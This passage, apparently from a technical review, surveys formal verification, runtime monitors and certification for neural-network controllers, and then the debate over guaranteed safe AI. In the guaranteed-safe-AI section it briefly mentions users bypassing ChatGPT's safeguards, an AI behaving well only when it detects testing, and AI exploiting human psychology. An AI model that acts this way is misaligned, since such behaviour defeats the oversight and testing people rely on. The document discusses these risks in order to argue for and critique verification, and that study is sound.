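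At 30 metres from the zone, the network keeps the car's speed constant, and the monitor allows it. The monitor would still accept any command from the network at the next two readings, 28.3 and 26.7 metres. Even after full acceleration at 26.7 metres, the car could have slowed down in time, with about 40 centimetres to spare. At the next reading, 25 metres, the monitor overrides the network's output and brakes. The car slows to 50 km/h almost 4 metres before the zone. It keeps braking because the formula still allows for possible acceleration, even though none has been commanded, and it enters the zone at 48 km/h.

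The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the network's input could even be an image. VerSAILLE needs a verifier that can handle the whole network, whereas a monitor checks only the action the network has just chosen. The guarantee also still holds if the network is retrained, or even if it keeps learning on the road. The drawback is that the safeguard may have to brake to override a network that a verifier would have rejected.

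### Deriving the monitor from the proof

The monitor has to react while the fallback still works. If it checks only whether the car is speeding inside the zone, it raises the alarm after the car has already broken the limit. Checking the invariant is better but still too late, because the proof no longer applies once the invariant is false.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore derive the monitor from the verified model, using a method called ModelPlex. The monitor checks, with a formula of the form ⟨α⟩φ, that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the present one. If such a run exists, what the car just did is consistent with the model, and the safety proof applies to it because the proof covers all runs of the model.

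A car can't search through all the runs of a hybrid program ten times a second, so KeYmaera X simplifies the formula beforehand. Some conditions turn out to be always true and drop out. What remains is arithmetic on measured values. For the motion of the car, with a plus sign for the new measurements, it includes

`x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2 and v⁺ = v + at and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε`

The last part also detects when a computer takes too long between two decisions. Unlike Platzer and Quesel's leftover formula for trains, which became a constraint, this one becomes a program.

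ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | After the controller chooses, before the command reaches the brakes | The model permits this action in this state |
| Model monitor | At the start of each round | The model can explain the change since the last measurement |
| Prediction monitor | After the controller chooses | No deviation within a stated bound can break the invariant before the next round |

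For the freeway speed limit model, KeYmaera X derived the controller monitor in about two seconds, with a proof that it is correct. The monitor has 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, so a car can evaluate it almost instantly. The model monitor for the same system came from an older version of the software and had 19,850 operators, many of them probably redundant. Mitsch and Platzer derived a prediction monitor only for a water tank.

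They also used the tank to show why one monitor is not enough. In a simulation, a controller adjusted the flow every two seconds, and the water had to stay below a maximum level. After four seconds, the controller commanded too much inflow. The controller monitor rejected the command and drained some water instead. Eight seconds later, a small extra inflow began that the model did not include. The controller monitor could not detect it because the controller's commands were all permitted. The model monitor detected it at the next measurement, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

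The monitor still has to be translated into machine code, and a mistake in that step could mean the proof no longer holds for the code that runs. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a tool by Rose Bohrer and colleagues that turns a verified model into a controller that a computer can run. The process includes a verified checker for the proofs that KeYmaera X exports.

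### When the road leaves the model

A monitor can detect that the model has failed, but by then it may be too late to do much about it.

Suppose the road is wet when the car from the earlier example is at 25 metres, so its brakes deliver 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2. After a tenth of a second, the car has slowed by only 0.15 metres per second instead of the expected 0.2. If the sensors are accurate enough, the model monitor detects the difference at once and triggers the fallback. But the car is already braking as hard as it can. It would need 28.3 metres to slow down enough, so it enters the zone at 51 km/h.

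An engineer who expects wet roads has to include them in the model beforehand. With b = 1.5, the safe distance is 34.5 metres, and the monitor uses that distance on dry days too, so it steps in earlier than dry roads require. Mitsch and Platzer also include sensor errors, clock drift and disturbances in the model. If the model left these out, the monitor would be useless, because no real measurement matches an equation exactly and the fallback would take over all the time.

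The prediction monitor handles deviations beyond the ordinary model if their size has a known bound. It allows an action only if the invariant would still hold under the worst of these deviations until the next round. Mitsch and Platzer say that safety guarantees are impossible without such a bound. The monitors can then only make a best effort, starting the fallback as soon as a measurement disagrees with the model.

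### Learning behind a monitor

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. If the program controls a real car while it learns, its errors can cause crashes. A proof about the finished network cannot prevent crashes during training, but a monitor can be in place from the first trial.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, call their version *justified speculative control*. In each round, the model monitor checks whether the last change fits the model. If it does, the learner may choose only among actions that the controller monitor permits. If it doesn't, the learner may speculate by choosing any action. This is justified because the proof no longer applies, so there is no proved reason to prefer the actions that the controller monitor permits.

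They prove that the learner never reaches an unsafe state, during training or afterwards, as long as the model describes the environment accurately. The theorem makes no assumption about how the learner works. The experiments used a very simple one, a table of expected rewards for a car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After training, Fulton and Platzer started the car from each initial state in which a crash was avoidable:

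| After 100,000 training steps | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, disturbed environment | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, disturbed environment | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors removed every crash in the first comparison, as the theorem guarantees, but the monitored car fell behind and lost the car ahead in 96% of cases. The paper says that the monitored learner falls behind less often than the unmonitored one, but its table shows that it does so more than five times as often. Most of the would-be crashes became cases of falling behind. Among runs without a crash, about 4% were steady with monitors and 3% without, so the monitors left the car about as bad at following as before. We can't infer from these figures how much a monitor would reduce a competent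 learner's performance, because neither learner was competent.

In the disturbed environment, the distance between the cars jumped by two units with a probability of 5%. The model didn't include these jumps, so the theorem no longer applied, and a few crashes occurred. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states the model describes whenever it was outside the model. With the largest disturbance they tried, crashes fell from 41 to 34, which is weak evidence that the reward helps.

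Letting a learner try anything once the model fails is debatable. On the wet road, the model is wrong about how well the brakes work, but braking is still the best action. Free choice makes more sense if the model has the effect of an action backwards, for example because someone has mixed up two cables. Fulton and colleagues later described the reward for returning to the model as not particularly principled. They also tried penalising the learner whenever a safeguard rejected its action, but this lowered its performance and did not steer it away from unsafe states.

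Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes a more cautious approach that starts with several proved models. The car may take only actions that are safe in all of them, and it drops a model when a measurement contradicts it. With one model for dry roads and one for wet, our car would have to keep to 34.5 metres at first. After braking once on a dry road, it could drop the wet model and go back to 26.3 metres.

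The guarantee holds only if one of the models stays correct the whole time. The basic version never restores a model it has dropped, so if it drops the wet-road model in the morning, the guarantee doesn't cover rain that afternoon. The method is therefore better suited to unknowns that stay fixed, such as a trailer's weight, than to changing conditions such as the weather.

### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues synthesize the safeguard, much as Coogan and Arcak computed their ramp meter. An engineer supplies a coarse model of the environment and a safety requirement in temporal logic. An algorithm then solves the same kind of game to produce a *shield*, which identifies the actions in each state that still leave a way to win.

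The shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces only unsafe actions. In both positions it blocks an action only if that action could endanger safety in the coarse model, so the learner can still optimise everything else, such as a smooth ride.

Solving the whole game matters because the action that causes an accident is often not the last one before it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. Kresse and colleagues make the same objection to safeguards that check only one step ahead. If our car is 20 metres from the zone at 60 km/h, it isn't breaking any limit yet, but a safeguard has no safe action left to substitute.

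The computation needed for a shield depends on the requirement and the coarse model, not on the learner's size. The coarse model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must allow for anything the real environment might do, which is difficult when motion is continuous. Fulton and Platzer object that shields of this kind can't express differential equations, which limits their use for vehicles. An engineer can divide distances and speeds into intervals, but must then show that the intervals cover the real motion, and the number of states grows as quickly as it did for the ramp meters.

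Reinforcement learning usually works with probabilities, while a shield or a proved envelope allows for every event that is possible in the model, however rare. Fulton and Platzer defend allowing for every possibility when safety is at stake, since a car on a long drive will sooner or later meet a disturbance with a probability of 5%.

### An envelope from industry

Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, published a similar proposal for cars in 2017, in a paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets rules for distances and reactions that an automated car must follow, whatever software plans its route. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one if another driver breaks them.

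For a car following another, RSS uses the same worst-case assumption as the 2011 cruise control proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor, and gives the same safe distance.

Disputes are mostly about which numbers to put into the formula. In the earlier example, two cars were travelling at 30 metres per second, braking could slow them by between 5 and 9 metres per second squared, and the required gap was 45 metres. If rain or worn tyres might reduce the follower's braking to only 3, the gap grows to 107 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 960 cars an hour instead of 2,100. If the follower can brake at 5 and we assume that no leader brakes harder than 6, the gap shrinks to 20 metres, but the guarantee fails behind any car that can brake harder than that.

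Koopman, Osyk and Weast raised this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Braking distance depends on slope, curvature and grip, which can change while the car is braking. They argue that a car that allows for the worst case may lose much of its freedom to move, and that in some situations safety cannot be guaranteed. A company that sets the numbers also decides how much risk to accept, and the proof does not cover that choice.

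### Sensors and fallbacks

A monitor can only check the numbers it receives. Suppose the sensors report that the zone is 30 metres away when it is really 24. The monitor lets the network accelerate, and a tenth of a second later the car has 22.3 metres left and needs 24.6 to stop.

The model monitor compares changes, so it would detect the error only if the error jumped. A sensor that always reads 6 metres too far still reports the correct changes. Engineers can include a known limit on the error in the model, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors only partly reveal their true state. But somebody must establish that limit, and for a camera this requires the same statistical evidence that perception contracts need.

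The other requirement is a fallback that is always available. The algorithm for justified speculative control assumes that at least one permitted action exists in every state the model covers. On the freeway, the car can brake, and once stopped it can stay where it is. Braking is safe only if the driver behind keeps enough distance.

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre, such as a climb or a circle, that is safe for as long as it lasts and leaves another safe manoeuvre available. This is why Jeannin and colleagues had to work out a separate safe region for each advisory, and why some encounters have no safe advisory left. For the network that doses vancomycin, the obvious fallback is to give no drug, which works only if the fallback is rarely needed.

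## What certification asks for

Proofs and monitors take time and money, and manufacturers usually do the safety work they need for approval first. If approval never depended on a proof, even easy proofs about neural networks would be rare. The 2016 clause mentions only infeasibility, so this section also looks at what regulators and standards require.

### Credit for proofs of ordinary software

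EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, grades programs by how dangerous a failure would be, up to safety integrity level 4. It recommends formal methods at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommends them at levels 3 and 4. Even at the top levels, a developer may use other techniques but has to justify the choice. EN 50716 replaced the standard in 2023.

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998 on software verified in this way. The software's developers used the B method, in which programmers start from a formal specification and refine it into code, proving that each step preserves the specification. They needed about 27,800 proofs for 86,000 lines of code. Behm and colleagues reported in 1999 that later testing had found no errors in the proved software. These proofs show that the code meets its specification but, unlike Platzer and Quesel's proof, they don't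 cover the motion of the train.

The aviation standard DO-178C lists objectives for airborne software, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. Developers usually meet these objectives with reviews and tests, but a 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them use formal analysis for some of them. In slides from 2019, Collins Aerospace, a large avionics supplier, says that formal methods may satisfy certification objectives and can replace some testing, but not all of it. The company gives lower costs as the real reason to use them, since finding a fault early saves expensive rework.

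ISO/IEC (2025) lists both EN 50128 and ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, as recommending formal verification, but ISO 26262's recommendation is weaker. It grades hazards from A to D and recommends formal verification of a software design only at C and D. At those levels it highly recommends semi-formal verification, which includes running an executable model of the design.

### Rules for networks, mostly still drafts

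These standards assume that people write software from requirements. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains where this assumption fails for neural networks. Avionics developers normally have to show that their tests exercised every part of the program, because an untested part may do something nobody asked for. A network's program consists of a few loops that multiply and add, so a handful of tests can exercise all of it while revealing little about how the network behaves. Developers also have to trace each line of code to a requirement, but no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement.

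The most detailed proposals for filling this gap come from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. It is a concept paper without the force of law, but companies can already use it to prepare for approval. Formal methods appear in two places:

- A developer has to check that the network is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera. EASA calls formal methods "promising" for this, but says that in the current state of research they appear limited to local evaluations.
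- After training, engineers convert the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and have to show that this preserved its properties. EASA expects that specific methods, such as formal ones, will be necessary here. Yet elsewhere it suggests that running the same test data again and getting the same results could be enough.

The paper also asks for evidence that the network is stable throughout its *operational design domain*, the full range of conditions in which it is meant to work. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that the available proofs fit this requirement badly, since most cover small regions. Its own approach for networks like those in ACAS Xu aims for agreement with the original policy at every point of a grid over all inputs.

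Binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) says that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The blog series *Christmas Challenge* reports that NPA 2025-07 excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is right, it doesn't cover the systems for which a proof would be most valuable.

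In June 2026 the agency also released a draft of the next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a status paper presented to aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) asks for robustness testing, representative data and monitoring in service, but does not mention formal methods.

SAE and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Such a standard is voluntary, although regulators can recognise it as one way to comply with their rules. The draft process that Cofer outlined in 2023 requires developers to show how the trained network responds to new inputs, to small disturbances and to inputs near the edge of its domain. He suggested starting with small networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs. To justify the claim that these networks have no unintended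 behaviour, developers could use formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing, so formal proof would be optional. He expected complex networks to fail these objectives for the time being.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has sponsored another approach. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) base the case for a learned system on a few "Overarching Properties" and try this approach on a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway.

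In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in cars. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it has no legal force of its own. Developers who follow it must give a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough, but they do not have to provide a formal proof.

Ladner and colleagues overstate what current rules require when they introduce their verification competition by calling formal guarantees "essential for certification and reliability". For many developers, the older standards are a larger obstacle to certifying a neural network. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that many of these standards do not directly consider machine learning, and that some explicitly forbid certain uses of it.

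### ForMuLA

EASA and Collins Aerospace ran a project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), to test how formal methods might fit into approval. It ended with a report in April 2023. The project used a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error does not directly affect the controls in flight.

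*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small set of weights along a series of measurements. The researchers turned two of its requirements into formulas. *Stability* means that a small change in the measurements changes the predicted life only slightly. *Monotonicity* means that signs of more wear never lead to a longer predicted life.

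Both requirements should hold for every possible input. Checking that directly would have been too hard, so Kirov and colleagues replaced each requirement with many local properties, one around each test data point. A verifier can handle these much as it handles local robustness for an image. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the version Collins entered in VNN-COMP, between 2 and 16 measurements may change by 5% to 40%. Kirov and colleagues combined guaranteed bounds on the output, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for a violation.

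A proof around each test point does not cover the inputs between those neighbourhoods. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave it to future work to show that the substitution is reasonable and to bound how much it misses. The two properties also do not show that the estimate is accurate. A network that predicts 500 hours for every bearing is perfectly stable, and it is also monotonic because its prediction never rises.

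EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the agency's objectives. It also says the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

The choice of network made the demonstration easier but also limits what a developer gains from a proof. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) states that operators may rely on such health monitoring only for maintenance tasks that do not affect safety, and that the assurance rules for the software are still being written.

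### What car developers offer instead

US federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard requires a proof about driving software. Developers of automated cars instead present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a case meant to show the "absence of unreasonable risk". It covers the hardware and software, the car's behaviour on the road, and operations such as responding to a stranded vehicle. The driverless truck company Aurora bases its published framework on five claims, including that the truck drives proficiently and that it stays safe when something fails. Neither company needs a theorem about its networks to make its case, though a theorem could serve as evidence. The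 University of York's guidance on building such cases, *Verification of the learned model*, allows either tests or a formal approach.

Much of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In these simulations, the software avoided 75% of the crashes, compared with 62.5% for a model of a human who never looks away from the road. This comparison makes good use of rare events, but it covers only reconstructed crashes, and the other road users are simulated too.

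The rest comes from driving on real roads. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Such crashes are rare, so the estimate is uncertain.

### How many miles are enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If automated cars had the same death rate r and deaths occurred independently, the probability of driving n miles without one would be e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, this probability has to fall to 5%, which requires

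`n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles`

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without a death. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Fleets have grown since then. Two thousand cars driving as constantly as Kalra and Paddock assumed would cover 275 million miles in under eight months, but would still need 20 years to cover 8.8 billion. Collecting these miles also exposes the public to the risk before the evidence is available. And a software update can cast doubt on the evidence from earlier miles, as Fulton and colleagues objected.

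One alternative is to count less serious events. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would support the same statement about injuries. This is how Waymo could report meaningful results with 56.7 million miles. But a car could have few minor collisions and still make a rare mistake that kills someone, so a low injury rate does not show that the death rate is low. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with methods such as simulation, mathematical modelling and focused tests of hardware and software. They also recommended rules that change as evidence accumulates.

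The same calculation gives much longer test times in aviation. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. The National Academies contrast failure rates of that order with the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on a well-known image test. The two figures measure different things, since a misread image doesn't necessarily cause an accident, but testing alone could hardly close so large a gap. This makes proofs attractive, although someone still has to measure whether their assumptions hold.

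### Infeasible, or simply not required?

EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but limited to local evaluations, which is part of its reason for not asking for more. Regulators do not require proofs for perception partly because they are infeasible. Carmakers could not prove that a camera recognises every pedestrian, for example, because nobody has a formula that states that property.

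For small networks, the lack of a rule that demands or rewards a proof is a more plausible explanation than computing time. PyRAT checks nearly every ACAS Xu property within seconds, so if computing time were the only obstacle, we would expect developers to prove such properties routinely before putting a comparable network into service. So far, such proofs have come mainly from universities, competitions and demonstrations such as ForMuLA, though companies may also have done proofs that they never published.

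Pessimism about the technology can discourage such rules. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification partly on the grounds that exact verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. But the difficulty doesn't depend only on size. α,β-CROWN has proved narrow properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while some networks with a few hundred neurons remain difficult to verify. The paper's stronger objection is that exact methods need the network's weights, which an outside assessor may not have.

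Ordinary software helps to separate the two explanations, because proofs about it are often feasible and regulators already accept them. Yet slides by Collins Aerospace (2026) list scalability and tools designed for specialists among the barriers to formal methods. Permission to use a proof is evidently not enough to get developers to use one if tests are cheaper or more familiar. A customer's demands can matter more than a standard. RATP had train control software formally verified in the 1980s, and its Line 14 opened three years before the first edition of EN 50128.

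EASA's rules could show more directly why developers rarely submit proofs. If the rules accept either proofs or dense testing for small networks and developers submit proofs, a lack of regulatory recognition had probably been holding them back. If they choose testing, cost or a shortage of specialists is the more likely reason. Either result would be weak evidence about networks that process camera images, because developers would first have to find a property to prove.

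## Language models and other very large networks

Language models are far larger than any network in the verification competitions, and people use them for tasks that have no simple definition of success. All three premises could therefore apply more strongly to them than to networks that steer a car or an aircraft.

### The gap in size

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026, for which α,β-CROWN proved some robustness properties, have at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, more than two million times as many. Other researchers may have verified somewhat larger transformers, but that would hardly narrow the gap. Most companies no longer publish the size of their strongest models, but Kimi K2, whose developer released its weights in 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

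Some properties are easy to prove for a network of any size. The probabilities a language model gives to the next word always add up to 1, because the last step of the calculation divides each word's score by the total of the scores. If a short program deletes every web address from a model's answers, users will never see one, whatever the model's weights are. These proofs work because they don't depend on anything the model has learned, so they can't show whether its answers are any good.

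A property that depends on what the model has learned must hold for a huge number of inputs. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. For images, verifiers avoid this problem by checking only tiny changes to one photograph. This works less well for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a prompt, and a model that always gave the same answer to both versions would often be wrong.

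A language model also generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so even a chatbot is a kind of closed loop. A 500-token answer takes 500 runs of the network. Ladner and colleagues report that the original format for properties in VNN-COMP could not describe several runs of the same network. A new version, released in 2026, is meant to fix this.

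### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Most verifiers apply the same general procedure to every network of a given type. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first worked out what their networks had learned, then used this to shorten the proofs. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm the network carries out.

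"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer and about 8,300 parameters. The aim was to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, whereas local robustness covers only inputs near a given example. The correct output is easy to specify because everyone agrees which of four numbers is the largest.

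The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64, and running the model on all of them was feasible for at most four numbers.

The models use a simple method. In a transformer, *attention* determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and they mostly copy whichever number gets the most. Given 12, 31, 30 and 5, a model gives 31 about 3.4 times as much attention as 30 and gives 12 and 5 almost none, so it outputs 31.

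One shorter proof relies on each number contributing separately to the output. If the model is correct on 50, 10, 10, 20, on 50, 30, 30, 20, and on a few similar sequences, it must also be correct on 50, 10, 30, 20. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different values. Even shorter proofs rely on the model giving small numbers little attention. They treat every number well below the largest as if it were the one most likely to cause a mistake.

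| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up limits | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four rows cover the same models, so the decline from row to row comes only from the proofs. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last two proofs differ because the cruder one finds the worst case for each part of the calculation separately, as interval bounds do.

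The accuracy a proof can guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. The shortest proofs replace the model's attention pattern with a simplified one, and proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy for models that were closer to that simplification.

The method handled small, unexplained irregularities in the weights poorly, because a proof has to assume that the resulting errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices that the model multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices together first, but that would require the computation they were trying to save.

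Language models have dozens of layers, so such errors can accumulate over many more steps in a proof. They also contain components that these small transformers lacked. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors stay small in practice. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases, which would not be proofs in the sense of the freeway theorem.

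*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers that continue this work, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues. It also recommends the method as a test of explanations. If researchers have understood a network, their explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight limit. The test is useful even when the limit is too weak to certify anything.

### Guaranteed safe AI

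Some researchers want to extend proofs from vehicles to AI systems in general. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) Under their proposal, people wouldn't have to trust an AI that designs software or a machine, because the AI would also have to supply a proof that the design is safe, and a small trusted program would check the proof.

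Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a more general scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 co-authors, as are Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. The scheme has three parts, all of which also appear in the freeway proof:

| Part | Freeway speed limit | AI in general |
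|---|---|---|
| World model | Position, speed, braking power and delay of one car | How the AI's actions affect the world |
| Safety specification | The car obeys the limit from the sign onward | For example, no action that may plausibly harm a person |
| Verifier | KeYmaera | A program that produces a checkable proof or a limit on the probability of harm |

The three parts also match the three premises. The verifier has to handle the amount of computation required, someone has to write the specification, and the world model has to include all future effects that matter for safety.

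Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to handle both *Bayesian* uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, such as a 5% chance of rain, and *Knightian* uncertainty, which is a range of possibilities without probabilities. The freeway model uses Knightian uncertainty when it allows the car any acceleration between −b and A.

Their case for proofs starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during tests. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but deeper engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is better support for mathematical models than for proofs, because bridge engineers mostly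 rely on calculations with a generous safety margin.

### A model of the world

Critics have attacked each part of the scheme. Dickson (2024) begins with the world model, arguing in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical objects. Engineers verified that bugs would not cause the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software to fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

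The proofs about cars and trains go further because they include the physics of motion. But they depend on measured limits for brakes and delays, so they don't refute Dickson's point that nobody has an unconditional guarantee about a physical machine.

Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a Mars landing. Scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely what a new virus does to people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

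A proof doesn't need that much precision. Mitsch and colleagues did not simulate the brake pads, because a lower limit on braking power was enough. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the same kind of model, which includes everything that could happen and possibly more. A reply posted with Dickson's article adds that the proposal was to stop DNA synthesis machines from making certain pathogens, which does not require predicting the effect of every possible sequence.

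Engineers could verify a machine that compares each ordered sequence with a list of known pathogens, much as they verify other software. But the list would not include new pathogens. To catch those, biologists would need a rule that blocks every dangerous sequence but allows most useful ones, and they don't have one. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

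Another suggestion is to let an AI learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build models simple enough to analyse formally and correct them from experience. It cites work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. Learning the model would save people a lot of work, but the error measurements come from situations the agent has already met, so they have the same weakness as the test images behind a perception contract.

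Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this misreads the proposal, since a specification can contain probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues do say that specifications can be probabilistic, which makes the goal more realistic. A good model is still necessary, because a proof that the risk is below one in a million is only as reliable as the probabilities used in it.

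### A definition of harm

Harm is even harder to define than the appearance of a pedestrian. For example, a chatbot might have to avoid spreading misinformation. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, and that the chatbot's developers can't know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or ignore it.

The difficulty remains even when the environment is entirely software. Programmers can specify that their own program never reveals a password, but to specify that an AI agent never triggers an unknown flaw in someone else's server, they would need a description of every server the agent might reach, including its undiscovered flaws. They could easily specify a ban on all contact with other computers, but this would make the agent useless for most jobs.

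Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise. They suggest defining harm separately for each application, or using several specifications at once because any single one may be wrong. This works best for narrow tasks. For a network that runs a power grid, for example, harm can be defined as a voltage outside its limits.

Formal verification works worst for systems that talk to people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach for AI systems that could become unsafe to interact with directly because they might exploit human psychology. A commenter on the post asks how anyone could write a model that covers everything a human mind might do, or a specification that rules out manipulation. Not letting the AI talk directly with people would avoid this difficulty, but would also rule out the main way people use language models.

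Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under very strict definitions of these terms. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one assumed to be safe, and an AGI always matches or exceeds human ability. The result doesn't rule out proving a narrower property, such as a speed limit or a maximum dose.

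### Which machine the proof describes

Even a correct proof with a good specification depends on facts that someone has to measure. The freeway theorem needs only a car's position and speed and a few limits. Dickson argues that a model of people would need far more data than anyone can collect. A map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Worst-case limits again reduce the data needed, but only where someone knows limits narrow enough to be useful.

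The proof also has to apply to the machine people are using. A buyer can't easily tell whether a DNA synthesizer has the same circuits as the one in the proof, or whether it contains a hidden back door. Users of an online chatbot can't see which model is answering them. Dickson concludes that proofs would have to come with continuous inspections, and doubts that AI companies would agree to them.

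Advocates accept that this is a problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 programme thesis, Ammann wants people who did not produce a proof to have good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them. She lists cryptographic methods and secure supply chains as starting points that need more work.

She also plans run-time monitors like those of ModelPlex. The guarantee holds only while the world fits the model, and the monitor checks whether it does. Another commenter on the advocates' post calls monitoring an excellent idea but says a real guarantee would make it pointless, which overlooks this condition.

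### From guaranteeing AI to using AI for proofs

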